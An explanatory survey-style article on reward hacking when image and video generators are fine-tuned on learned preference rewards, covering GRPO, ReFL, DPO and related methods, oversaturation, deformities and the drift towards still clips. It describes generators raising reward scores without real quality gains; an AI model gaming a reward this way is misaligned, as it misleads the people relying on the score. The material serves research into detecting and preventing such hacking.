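# Reward hacking in preference-tuned image and video generators, and the loss of motion it causes

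## How image and video generators are fine-tuned on human preferences

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of image and video generators. A generator first learns what images and footage look like from a very large collection of captioned images or clips. This data is noisy and holds little information about which of two acceptable results a person would prefer. Developers therefore collect human judgements of generated samples and adjust the generator until its output agrees with those judgements more often. In most cases they also train a second network, the reward model, on human comparisons or ratings. It can score any image or clip, and during tuning its scores replace those of a human judge.

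A generator can raise its score without producing anything people like better, which researchers call reward hacking. In video, this often produces clean, safe-looking clips in which little moves. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) named this pattern motion collapse in *GraftOOD*. The reward rises during tuning while the measured movement falls.

### Flow matching

*Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of post-training for video generators, describes flow matching with a transformer network as the dominant design. The open models Wan and HunyuanVideo both use it. An encoder compresses the clip in space and time, the network works on this compressed version rather than on pixels, and a decoder turns the result back into frames.

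For each training example the developer takes a clean clip $x_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the clip is intact and at $t=1$ only noise remains. As $t$ grows, the mixture changes at the constant rate $v = \epsilon - x_0$, the velocity. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt $c$, and training reduces the squared error of its velocity prediction:

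$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2$$

Take a single number in place of a clip. If the clean value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $t$ is 0.25, the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −1.2. Going back along the velocity for the time already elapsed recovers the clean value: 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8. With real clips one such jump fails, because many different clips could have led to the same noisy mixture and the network can only predict the average of their velocities. Generation therefore starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and runs the path backwards in small steps, often several dozen, with a new prediction at each. The procedure is deterministic: the same prompt and the same starting noise always give the same clip. (Some papers put the noise at $t=0$ and the clip at $t=1$, which flips signs in the formulas and changes nothing else.)

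### Reward models

The usual raw material for a reward model is a pair of samples for one prompt, together with a person's choice between them. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, links such choices to scores. If the reward model gives sample A the score $r_A$ and sample B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

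Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people choose A 73 per cent of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. In the second case, the update pushes the two scores towards each other, and repeated updates eventually push them past each other. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero.

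Reward models also learn from judgments on which people often disagree. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one of the earliest reward models for generated images on 136,892 pairs compared by annotators. It picked the image people preferred in 65 per cent of the test pairs, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

Five reward models come up repeatedly in work on image and video tuning:

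- PickScore rates a single image against its prompt and learned from people's choices between two images.
- HPSv3, which Ma and colleagues published in 2025, also rates single images; for video, researchers score separate frames and average the results.
- VideoScore, from He and colleagues in 2024, predicts human ratings of a whole clip on several aspects.
- VisionReward uses a vision-language model to answer a list of questions about an image or clip and adds up the weighted answers.
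- VideoReward gives a clip separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment.

VideoReward comes from the VideoAlign project, and some papers call the model VideoAlign. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, built it from 108,000 clips by 12 text-to-video systems, arranged into 182,000 pairs. For each pair, professional annotators recorded a win, a loss or a tie on each of the three aspects. They also rated every clip from 1 to 5, so the team could train one model on ratings and another on comparisons. The model trained on comparisons was more accurate at every size of training set. To use the ties, the team added them as a third outcome in the Bradley-Terry formula. At the setting they chose, if the model scores one clip a point higher than the other, the formula gives a 58 per cent chance of a tie, a 35 per cent chance that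 the higher-scoring clip wins and a 7 per cent chance that the other wins.

The network computes its visual and motion scores from the video alone, before processing the prompt, because otherwise the same clip received different visual scores under different prompts. The motion score therefore cannot measure whether the movement requested in the prompt took place, and only the text-alignment score can.

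### Backpropagating the reward through sampling

A reward model and each step of the generator are differentiable, so one can compute how a small change in the generator's weights would change the score of a finished sample, and then adjust the weights to raise that score. This method needs prompts and a reward model whose gradients are available, but no human labels beyond those used to train the reward model.

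Xu and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 as reward feedback learning (ReFL). Their sampler took 40 steps. They ran it without tracking gradients up to a randomly chosen step between the 30th and the 40th, took one more step with gradients, predicted the clean image from there, and sent the reward's gradient back through that one step. They chose late steps because, when they scored the images predicted during sampling, good and bad generations all scored low up to step 15 and became reliably distinguishable only after step 30. They also kept the original training loss on real images to slow overfitting.

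Some months later, Clark, Vicol and colleagues proposed DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). DRaFT sends the gradient back through all 50 steps or only the last few. The full version suffered from exploding gradients, and going back a single step gave the best reward for the computing time. Xu and colleagues, however, had reported that training on the last step alone was very unstable. The two teams used different reward models and training set-ups, so each team's result may not hold for the other's set-up.

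The advantage of this approach is speed. Clark and colleagues used it to reach high scores on an aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method. Its drawback for video is memory use, since the reward model and the generator's activations must fit in memory at the same time.

### Policy gradients and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the generator produces samples from prompts, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the steps that led to high-scoring samples more probable. The update doesn't need gradients of the reward, so the scores can come from a rule-based check, such as counting objects, or from a neural network.

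The version now in common use is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which came from language models. For one prompt the generator produces a group of $G$ samples, and each sample's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Four samples with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 would give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation makes training insensitive to the scale of the reward, so a tiny but consistent difference in score can affect the update as strongly as a large one.

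Flow-matching models normally use a deterministic sampler, which has no step probabilities for training to raise or lower. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) makes the sampler random by adding fresh noise at every step and correcting the drift so that the distribution of samples at each time $t$ stays the same. Each step is then a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean, so its probability has a simple formula. The update multiplies the sample's advantage by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. All steps of a sample receive the same advantage because only the finished image has a score. To save time, *Flow-GRPO* generates training samples in 10 steps but keeps the usual 40 for actual use.

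Their objective also contains a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages the tuned model from drifting away from the original. For a flow model, this penalty reduces to a weighted squared difference between the two networks' velocity predictions. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the same month, leaves the penalty out by default. It applies GRPO to video, with HunyuanVideo as the text-to-video generator and VideoReward's scores as the reward, and starts all samples in a group from the same noise.

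The approach spread quickly. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that followed Flow-GRPO, across images, video, speech and 3D models.

### Velocity regression

Adding noise at every step and storing the whole path takes a lot of compute and memory, and the training signal is very different from the loss the generator was first trained on. Velocity regression uses that original loss again. In a simple version from VideoReward's companion experiments, Liu and colleagues multiplied the ordinary flow-matching loss on each clip by the exponential of the clip's reward. This gives high-scoring clips more weight but doesn't teach the generator what to avoid.

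Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, brought the bad samples in. Each round of their method runs as follows:

1. The current sampling copy of the generator produces several clean samples for a prompt, with any sampler.
2. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm converts each score to a number $r$ between 0 and 1. A sample at the group's average gets 0.5.
3. The algorithm mixes each finished sample with new noise, exactly as in pretraining, and computes the velocity $v$ that belongs to the mixture.
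4. The network trains on the loss below, after which the sampling copy moves part of the way towards the updated weights.

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r\,\lVert v_\theta^{+} - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^{-} - v\rVert^2 \,\right]$$

$$v_\theta^{+} = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta, \qquad v_\theta^{-} = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling copy's prediction. When $\beta = 1$, the network's own prediction is $v_\theta^{+}$ and its mirror image about $v_{\text{old}}$ is $v_\theta^{-}$. For a single sample, the prediction that minimises the loss is $v_{\text{old}} + (2r-1)(v - v_{\text{old}})$. A sample with $r=1$ therefore moves the prediction to the sample's velocity $v$, one with $r=0$ moves it equally far in the opposite direction, and an average sample, with $r=0.5$, leaves it at $v_{\text{old}}$. Zheng and colleagues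 report that training on the positive part alone led to collapse.

DiffusionNFT needs neither probabilities nor stored paths. In direct comparisons on images, it was between 3 and 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, and much of the 2026 work on video builds on it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that DiffusionNFT and several related methods share one structure. They multiply the flow-matching loss by a weight that depends on the reward and may be negative, then add an anchor, a term that keeps the prediction close to that of a reference model. Fu and colleagues compare DiffusionNFT with a GRPO method and with FlowAWR, another velocity-regression method, from 2026. They tune the small open model Wan2.1-1.3B on HPSv3 scores averaged across frames.

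### Direct preference optimisation

DPO does not use a reward model during training. It trains the generator on a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred sample $x_w$ and a rejected sample $x_l$, chosen beforehand by people or a reward model. A frozen copy of the original generator serves as the reference, and no new samples are added during training.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the method for language models from the same objective that reinforcement learning pursues: a high reward, minus $\beta$ times the KL distance from the reference model. That objective has a known best solution. The optimal model $\pi$ takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales. Solving the equation for the reward gives

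$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

where $Z(c)$ is the rescaling factor, which no one can compute in practice. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the generator itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

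The implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, measures how much more probable a sample is under the tuned model than under the reference model.

Image and video generators do not supply these probabilities. Diffusion-DPO, the 2024 adaptation for image models, substitutes prediction errors, and Liu and colleagues, the VideoReward team, rewrote it for flow matching. Let $e(x)$ stand for the squared error of a velocity prediction on sample $x$. The loss becomes

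$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[\,(e_\theta(x_w)-e_{\text{ref}}(x_w)) - (e_\theta(x_l)-e_{\text{ref}}(x_l))\,\big]\right)\right]$$

A clip's implicit reward is now the amount by which the tuned generator predicts the clip's velocity better than the reference does. The loss depends only on the difference between the two clips' rewards. If the error grows by 0.02 on the preferred clip and by 0.10 on the rejected one, the loss still falls, although the generator has become worse at predicting both. The derivation also gives a $\beta$ that shrinks as the noise level rises. Liu and colleagues found that this schedule produced reward hacking and visual artefacts, and held $\beta$ constant instead.

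DPO is still used for video. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) applies the DPO loss directly to human labels. Without a reward model, there is no scorer to exploit, but the generator learns any consistent bias in the labels.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

The fine-tuning methods differ in how much they raise the reward score. Xue and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator, on HPS-v2.1, a predecessor of HPSv3. The untuned model scored 0.239. DPO raised the score to 0.241, ReFL to 0.357 and their own GRPO method to 0.365. Because HPS-v2.1 only predicts human preference, these results show which method raises its score most, not which produces the images people prefer.

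Reward hacking means that the reward model's score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. This happened in the same team's work on FLUX, a newer image generator. Tuning on HPS-v2.1 alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered the GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. GenEval uses object detectors to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. In the Flow-GRPO work, Liu and colleagues also count a loss of variety between images as reward hacking, even if the individual images are no worse.

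Over-optimisation means continuing to optimise a reward after true quality has stopped improving. Clark and colleagues saw the typical pattern when they trained a generator on an aesthetic score. The images improved for a while, but later the generator produced nearly the same high-scoring picture again and again. Because the reward keeps rising both before and after quality stops improving, detecting that point requires a measurement that the training did not optimise.

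### Dynamic Degree

Researchers usually measure movement with Dynamic Degree, a test in VBench, the benchmark suite for video generators that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. The test uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between two frames. VBench samples about eight frames per second and computes the flow between neighbouring samples with a neural network called RAFT.

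For each pair of frames, the program averages the largest 5 per cent of the displacements, so that a small moving subject in front of a still background can register, and compares this average with a threshold. The threshold is 6 pixels for a frame whose shorter side measures 256 pixels, and it grows in proportion to that side because the same movement covers more pixels at a higher resolution. For the 832 × 480 clips that Fu and colleagues collected to match their generator, it is 6 × 480/256 = 11.25 pixels. A clip counts as dynamic if roughly a quarter of its frame pairs exceed the threshold, and otherwise as static. Dynamic Degree is the percentage of dynamic clips in the test set.

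In Fu and colleagues' experiments, untuned Wan2.1-1.3B has a Dynamic Degree of 48.61, which means that just under half of its clips pass. The score does not measure how much those clips move. At 832 × 480, a clip with displacements of 12 pixels throughout counts the same as one with displacements of 60 pixels, and a clip that stays at 11 pixels does not count. A generator could therefore halve the movement in all its fast clips without changing its Dynamic Degree, as long as they stayed above the threshold, but slightly slowing many clips just above the threshold would lower the score sharply. A clip can also pass with movement that looks wrong, because the program measures displacement whatever its cause.

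## How image generators exploit a preference reward

Researchers noticed reward hacking in still images before they studied it in video. In 2023, Clark and colleagues saw their generator repeat one high-scoring picture. Black and colleagues introduced DDPO, an early policy-gradient method for image generators, and found that too much optimisation spoiled the images. These were side observations in papers about new training methods.

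Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) tested reward models in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. Their benchmark, TIA2, contains 27,500 images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 550 prompts. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt. On prompts that ask for a number of objects, such as "three deer", ImageReward ranked a matching image above a non-matching one about 66 per cent of the time and PickScore about 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Generators tuned on such rewards left out objects, added others or drew the wrong number.

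Kim and colleagues concluded that over-optimisation is worst when the reward agrees poorly with human judgement. Their remedy, TextNorm, compares an image's score for the real prompt with its scores for altered prompts, such as "three dogs" in place of "two dogs". Human judges found the resulting images matched their prompts better, but image quality fell somewhat when TextNorm was used with DDPO.

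Later work examined which rewards produce which defects, and whether the optimiser contributes. Hacking appears even in GRPO runs, which never use the reward's gradients, but using them directly may make it more likely. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to hacking for this reason.

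### Over-stylised and deformed images

Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro, an open model that generates an image token by token, much as a language model generates text. They used three rewards, one at a time:

- HPS, an earlier relative of HPSv3, which predicts human preference;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present;
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

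A fourth run combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and the team tracked several scores that the generator was not optimising.

Each run mainly improved the scores closest to its own reward. Training with HPS raised the preference and aesthetic scores but lowered object correctness and agreement with the prompt, and the metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training with Grounding DINO or ORM raised the object scores but lowered the preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores. PickScore did not rise consistently with any of the rewards.

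Optimising for HPS produced images with vivid backgrounds and colours too saturated to look real. The two prompt-matching rewards produced plain scenes with one object in the middle, which are easy for a detector to process. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS made the scores more stable, but the images were still oversaturated.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar colour problems in FLUX, a flow-matching model. With HPSv2 as the reward, image quality collapsed around step 160 into heavy over-saturation while the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, a multimodal language model that rates images, the images grew unnaturally dark instead. Both runs used the same generator and training algorithm, so the difference in style comes from the reward.

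Neither team measured saturation or brightness, and Hong and colleagues also judged the loss of variety by eye. This matters because the scores in Wang and colleagues' tables do not reliably reflect the damage. The HPSv2-tuned FLUX beats the untuned model on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, none of which it was trained on. Only its scores on prompt-following tests fell, with GenEval dropping from 62.9 to 59.3 out of 100. Tuning on UnifiedReward raised every summary score, including GenEval, although the images visibly darkened. A second preference model is therefore a weak check on the first, probably because both learned from similar human choices.

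The other class of failure is deformed images. Hong and colleagues found bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. These deformities appeared under all four reward settings, so unlike over-saturation, they are not linked to one type of reward.

To see why the rewards fail to filter out such images, the team collected 202 pairs, each with a clean image and a deformed one for the same prompt. A useful reward should score the clean image higher. In the accuracy column, a tie counts as half correct.

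| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Deformed image higher | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80 |

HPS ranks pairs of images only slightly better than chance. Grounding DINO gives most pairs identical scores because it can still detect a warped handbag as a handbag. Tied scores provide no training signal, and the generator can deform an object without losing any reward.

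It is less clear that tuning makes deformation worse. Hong and colleagues report that no existing reward meaningfully improved their artifact measure during training, which shows that the defects persist. On WISE, a benchmark that GPT-4o scores, each of the three rewards, used alone, raised the realism of the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. With the seven-billion-parameter version, HPS lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and Grounding DINO lowered it to 0.52, while ORM raised it to 0.58. Generators clearly over-saturate images because the reward favours it, but many of the deformities look more like faults of the original generator that the reward never penalised.

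### A reward for spotting artifacts

ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, is Hong and colleagues' proposed fix. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and compare the probabilities it gives to the answers "yes" and "no":

$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

If "no" gets 0.6 and "yes" gets 0.3, the image scores 0.67. The team left the vision-language model unchanged and used about 200 labelled images to automatically improve the wording of a one-line question. Each round collects the images scored wrongly with the current wording, generates possible reasons for the errors, rewrites the question to address them and keeps the versions that best fit the labels. One resulting prompt mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate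 artistic styles.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS during training raised the larger Janus-Pro's realism on WISE from 0.47 to 0.66. Its aesthetic score fell from 0.65 to 0.58, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The smaller model's realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58, and its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Realism also improved in every other reward setting the team tried.

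The gains were much smaller on a second benchmark, which uses fine-tuned multimodal models as judges. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and Grounding DINO barely changed the larger model's total there, which was 1.015 with ArtifactReward and 1.016 without it.

The 80 per cent accuracy may be optimistic, since Hong and colleagues do not describe using separate images to develop the question and to test it. The benchmark judges are also all models, so the results do not show that people would see the same improvement. ArtifactReward is a learned score too, and it gives the deformed image the higher score in 39 of 202 pairs. A generator trained on it for long enough could learn to exploit those errors too.

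### Unrequested people and a drift towards animation

Some hacked images have no obvious defect. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that scores an image from its latent, the generator's compressed representation of it, rather than from the finished pixels. They attached a scoring head to the network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons. The model mixes the latent with a moderate amount of noise, because the underlying network was trained on noisy inputs, and computes the score from the network's internal features.

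One step of ReFL needs about half as much peak memory with this latent reward as with HPSv3. The latent reward is somewhat less accurate, matching human choices 71.5 per cent of the time on average across four test sets, against 74.8 per cent for HPSv3.

In 150 steps of ReFL, the reward rose together with PickScore, which the team had kept out of training, and they saw no obvious hacking. They then ran a faster variant of Flow-GRPO for longer. PickScore first rose with the reward, then stalled or declined, while the reward itself levelled off or began to fluctuate. By step 780, two patterns had appeared:

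- The generator put people into scenes whose prompts had not asked for any, because the reward tends to score images with people higher.
- When a prompt did not specify a photograph or a realistic style, the output drifted towards anime and illustration.

The second pattern can appear even when every image fits the prompt. An illustrated spaceship is a reasonable answer to a request for a spaceship, so the problem shows only when image after image comes out as an illustration. An artifact detector that ignores deliberate styles would probably miss it. Liu and colleagues show examples of both patterns but do not count how often they occur.

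They also found that an attractive image with small mismatches to the prompt tends to earn a higher reward than a plainer one that follows the prompt exactly. They suspect that most reward models built on a vision network share this weakness, and suggest adding a separate score for how well the image matches the text.

In experiments, ReFL's pretraining loss, the KL penalty and tighter clipping all delayed reward hacking. Methods such as GRPO-Guard and GARDO also constrain the optimiser without changing the reward.

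### How GRPO inflates trivial score differences

A reward model's biases are often small, but training can still push a generator far towards them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation in GRPO. Images that one generator makes for one prompt tend to look alike, so their scores lie close together. GRPO then divides by a tiny standard deviation, which magnifies the small differences between scores.

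Take four images with scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80. The mean is 0.80, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0^2 + 0.01^2 + (-0.01)^2 + 0^2}{4}} \approx 0.0071$$

Dividing the differences by 0.0071 gives advantages of 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. This division removes the scale of the scores, so the update pushes towards the second image and away from the third as hard as it would if the gaps were much wider, even if a difference of 0.01 is meaningless to a human viewer. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage.

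A small but consistent bias in the reward adds up over many updates, whereas chance differences would favour different features in different groups and largely cancel out. Suppose the reward always gives slightly more saturated images an extra 0.01. When the images in a group would otherwise score equally, saturation alone determines which of them the update reinforces, and it does so at full strength. Inflation can thus explain how a slight bias comes to dominate training, while the bias determines what the images look like.

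Wang and colleagues support the diagnosis by comparing their two reward models. HPSv2's scores vary less within a group than UnifiedReward's, and images from the generator trained with HPSv2 went wrong earlier. This is consistent with the diagnosis, but the two reward models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the spread in scores.

### Pairwise win rates

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with the results of a small tournament. For each prompt, the generator produces eight images, and a second model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares them two at a time. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

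$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

Here $G$ is again the group size, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if image $i$ beats image $j$ and 0 otherwise. The win rates then go through the usual GRPO normalisation. Eight images need 28 comparisons per prompt. In the team's timing test, the comparisons raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

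Wang and colleagues argue that win rates keep the standard deviation from becoming tiny because they spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. The example above only partly supports this, because the algorithm still divides by the standard deviation. If the tie between the two images at 0.80 counts as half a win for each, the win rates are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5. After normalisation, the advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, the same as before.

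Win rates limit the effect of outliers. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, they reduce the top image's advantage from 1.60 to 1.34. A dedicated comparison model may also rank the images differently, and so change which ones the update reinforces.

To separate the effect of the new training signal from that of the new reward model, the team converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores to win rates and trained on those. UniGenBench, in the table below, is the team's own benchmark of prompt-following. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the majority judgment of human annotators on 83 per cent of 400 sampled checks.

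| Training signal for FLUX | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from pairwise comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 |

Switching from scores to win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and switching to the comparison model, a better judge, added another 5.1. Despite the smaller gain, Wang and colleagues regard the switch to win rates as the key to stability, because it had already removed much of the drift toward dark images on its own, though the evidence for this is again visual.

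The method tolerates some error in the comparisons. When the team reversed a random 10% of the comparison results during training, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92, well above the score-based runs. Compared with training on UnifiedReward scores, the method improved most at rendering text (from 34.4 to 47.1) and on prompts that require logical reasoning (from 32.1 to 44.1).

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, accept the diagnosis and change the normalisation. They subtract the group mean but no longer divide by the group's standard deviation. They then raise each difference to a power greater than one, keeping its sign, and normalise across the whole batch of prompts. With a power of two, a difference ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so near-ties have almost no effect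 on the update.

In tests on FLUX, training with DanceGRPO lowered the GenEval score to 0.54, while the proposed method reached 0.67. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the two methods scored 0.51 and 0.53. The proposed method relies on large score differences reflecting real quality. If an exploitable feature such as strong colour earns a large bonus, the same formula would amplify it.

### Movement

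A viewer who has seen enough of the generator's output can judge colour, anatomy, style and missing objects from a single picture, but not movement. A runner caught in mid-stride looks the same whether the next frame shows the foot landing or the same pose again. A video generator can therefore avoid every fault described above and still produce clips in which nothing moves, and a reward that scores frames one at a time cannot detect the lack of motion.

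## Why preference labels and video reward models favour still clips

Preference labels can favour still clips before anyone trains a reward model. Video generators handle slow scenes better than fast ones. A person sitting at a table usually looks right, while a gymnast's legs may bend the wrong way, merge or flicker. Annotators who dislike such flaws will often choose the clip with less motion, even if they have nothing against motion itself. Wu and colleagues describe this motion bias in their work on DenseDPO and compare it to the verbosity bias in language models, where annotators tend to favour longer answers.

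### How the bias enters the labels

Wu and colleagues used a generator to make two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts, starting each clip from different random noise. Such clips usually differ in layout and amount of motion, so a typical pair might contain a clean, nearly static clip and a livelier one with distorted limbs. Two annotators compared each pair, and a reviewer corrected errors. About 10,000 pairs had a clear winner.

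The annotators considered text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency (roughly, whether things keep their shape and identity from frame to frame). The amount of movement was not a criterion. A still clip is therefore unlikely to lose on visual quality and very unlikely to lose on temporal consistency. It can lose on text alignment, but only if the annotator penalises the missing action. The prompts came from a collection filtered for demanding action, such as skateboard jumps and figure skating, so calm prompts alone do not explain why annotators chose calm clips.

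Other teams include movement in their labels. In *Think, then Score*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to compare clips on five aspects of how well they match the prompt, including dynamics and camera movement.

Wu and colleagues do not report how often the slower clip won, so their main evidence is indirect. When they trained a generator on these labels with ordinary DPO, its Dynamic Degree fell while the other measures improved. This training used no reward model, and the fall was largely avoided when they used the same loss on pairs of clips with similar movement. The labels are therefore a more likely cause than the DPO loss.

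*McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong negative correlation between clips' ratings for object or camera movement and their ratings for visual quality. The ratings came from a vision-language model trained on 121,100 annotated videos from five public datasets to rate each aspect of a clip separately. The team gives this correlation as its reason for reweighting preference pairs by their movement. Fast clips may contain more flaws, or the model may have learned from its training labels to mark them down.

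### A worked example

People who like movement can still produce labels that favour stillness, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose every pair contains one moving clip and one still clip. Moving clips are flawed 60 per cent of the time and still clips 10 per cent, independently of each other. Raters always prefer an unflawed clip to a flawed one. When both clips are flawed or neither is, they choose the moving one 90 per cent of the time.

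| Moving clip | Still clip | Share of all pairs (%) | Still clip wins (% of all pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Clean | 54 | 54.0 |
| Clean | Flawed | 4 | 0.0 |
| Flawed | Flawed | 6 | 0.6 |
| Clean | Clean | 36 | 3.6 |
| Total | | 100 | 58.2 |

The still clip wins 58.2 per cent of the pairs, although every rater in the example strongly prefers movement when the flaws are equal. A Bradley-Terry model that knows only which clip moves would fit this win rate with a score gap of

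$$\log\frac{0.582}{0.418} \approx 0.33$$

in favour of the still clip.

The result depends on how many of the generator's moving clips are flawed. If only 50 per cent were flawed, still and moving clips would win equally often. At 80 per cent, still clips would win 74.6 per cent of the pairs. A reward model trained on the labels keeps any preference for still clips that they contain, even if a later generator can produce fast movement without the flaws.

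What the reward model learns about movement also depends on how well it detects flaws. A model that detected every flaw could learn the raters' actual taste, which is a bonus for movement of $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ when flaws are equal, while one that detected none would learn the penalty of 0.33. If the model detects a quarter of the flaws and raises no false alarms, the still clip wins 53.6 per cent of the pairs in which the model detects no flaws, so stillness remains a useful sign that a clip is clean. If it detects half of the flaws, that share drops to 46.2 per cent and the labels in those pairs begin to favour movement.

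Favouring still clips is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model fits its labels using an easy feature that merely accompanies the one people care about. Stillness is probably easier to recognise than a defect such as a badly formed hand. Wang and colleagues argue that reward models that output a score directly are prone to shortcut learning because they must infer fine differences between clips from a coarse label that records only which clip won.

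One analysis of real comparisons gives movement a positive weight. *VidRouteBench* (2026), a benchmark for choosing among video generators, fits a weighted sum of twelve automatic scores to 3,060 human choices between clips. Movement between frames receives a weight of 0.174, compared with 0.600 for VideoReward's text-alignment score. The fit does not allow negative weights, so it could not have shown a penalty for movement, but it could have set the weight to zero, as it did for two other scores. On the natural reading, more movement counts in a clip's favour, which agrees with the example in that people like movement once other scores have accounted for quality. Temporal consistency also receives a weight of 0.174, and moving clips usually score lower on it, so a clip may lose much of what it gains by moving.

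### Frozen clips against the originals

To test whether reward models have the same bias as the annotators, Wu and colleagues took 10,000 clips from their training data, each 121 frames long. They made a frozen version of each clip by repeating a single frame for the full length, then scored both versions with two reward models. They repeated the test with four different frames. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the frozen version received the higher score.

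| Copied frame | VisionReward | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6 | 20.3 |
| 24 | 68.3 | 17.8 |
| 48 | 69.8 | 17.7 |
| 96 | 69.1 | 17.9 |

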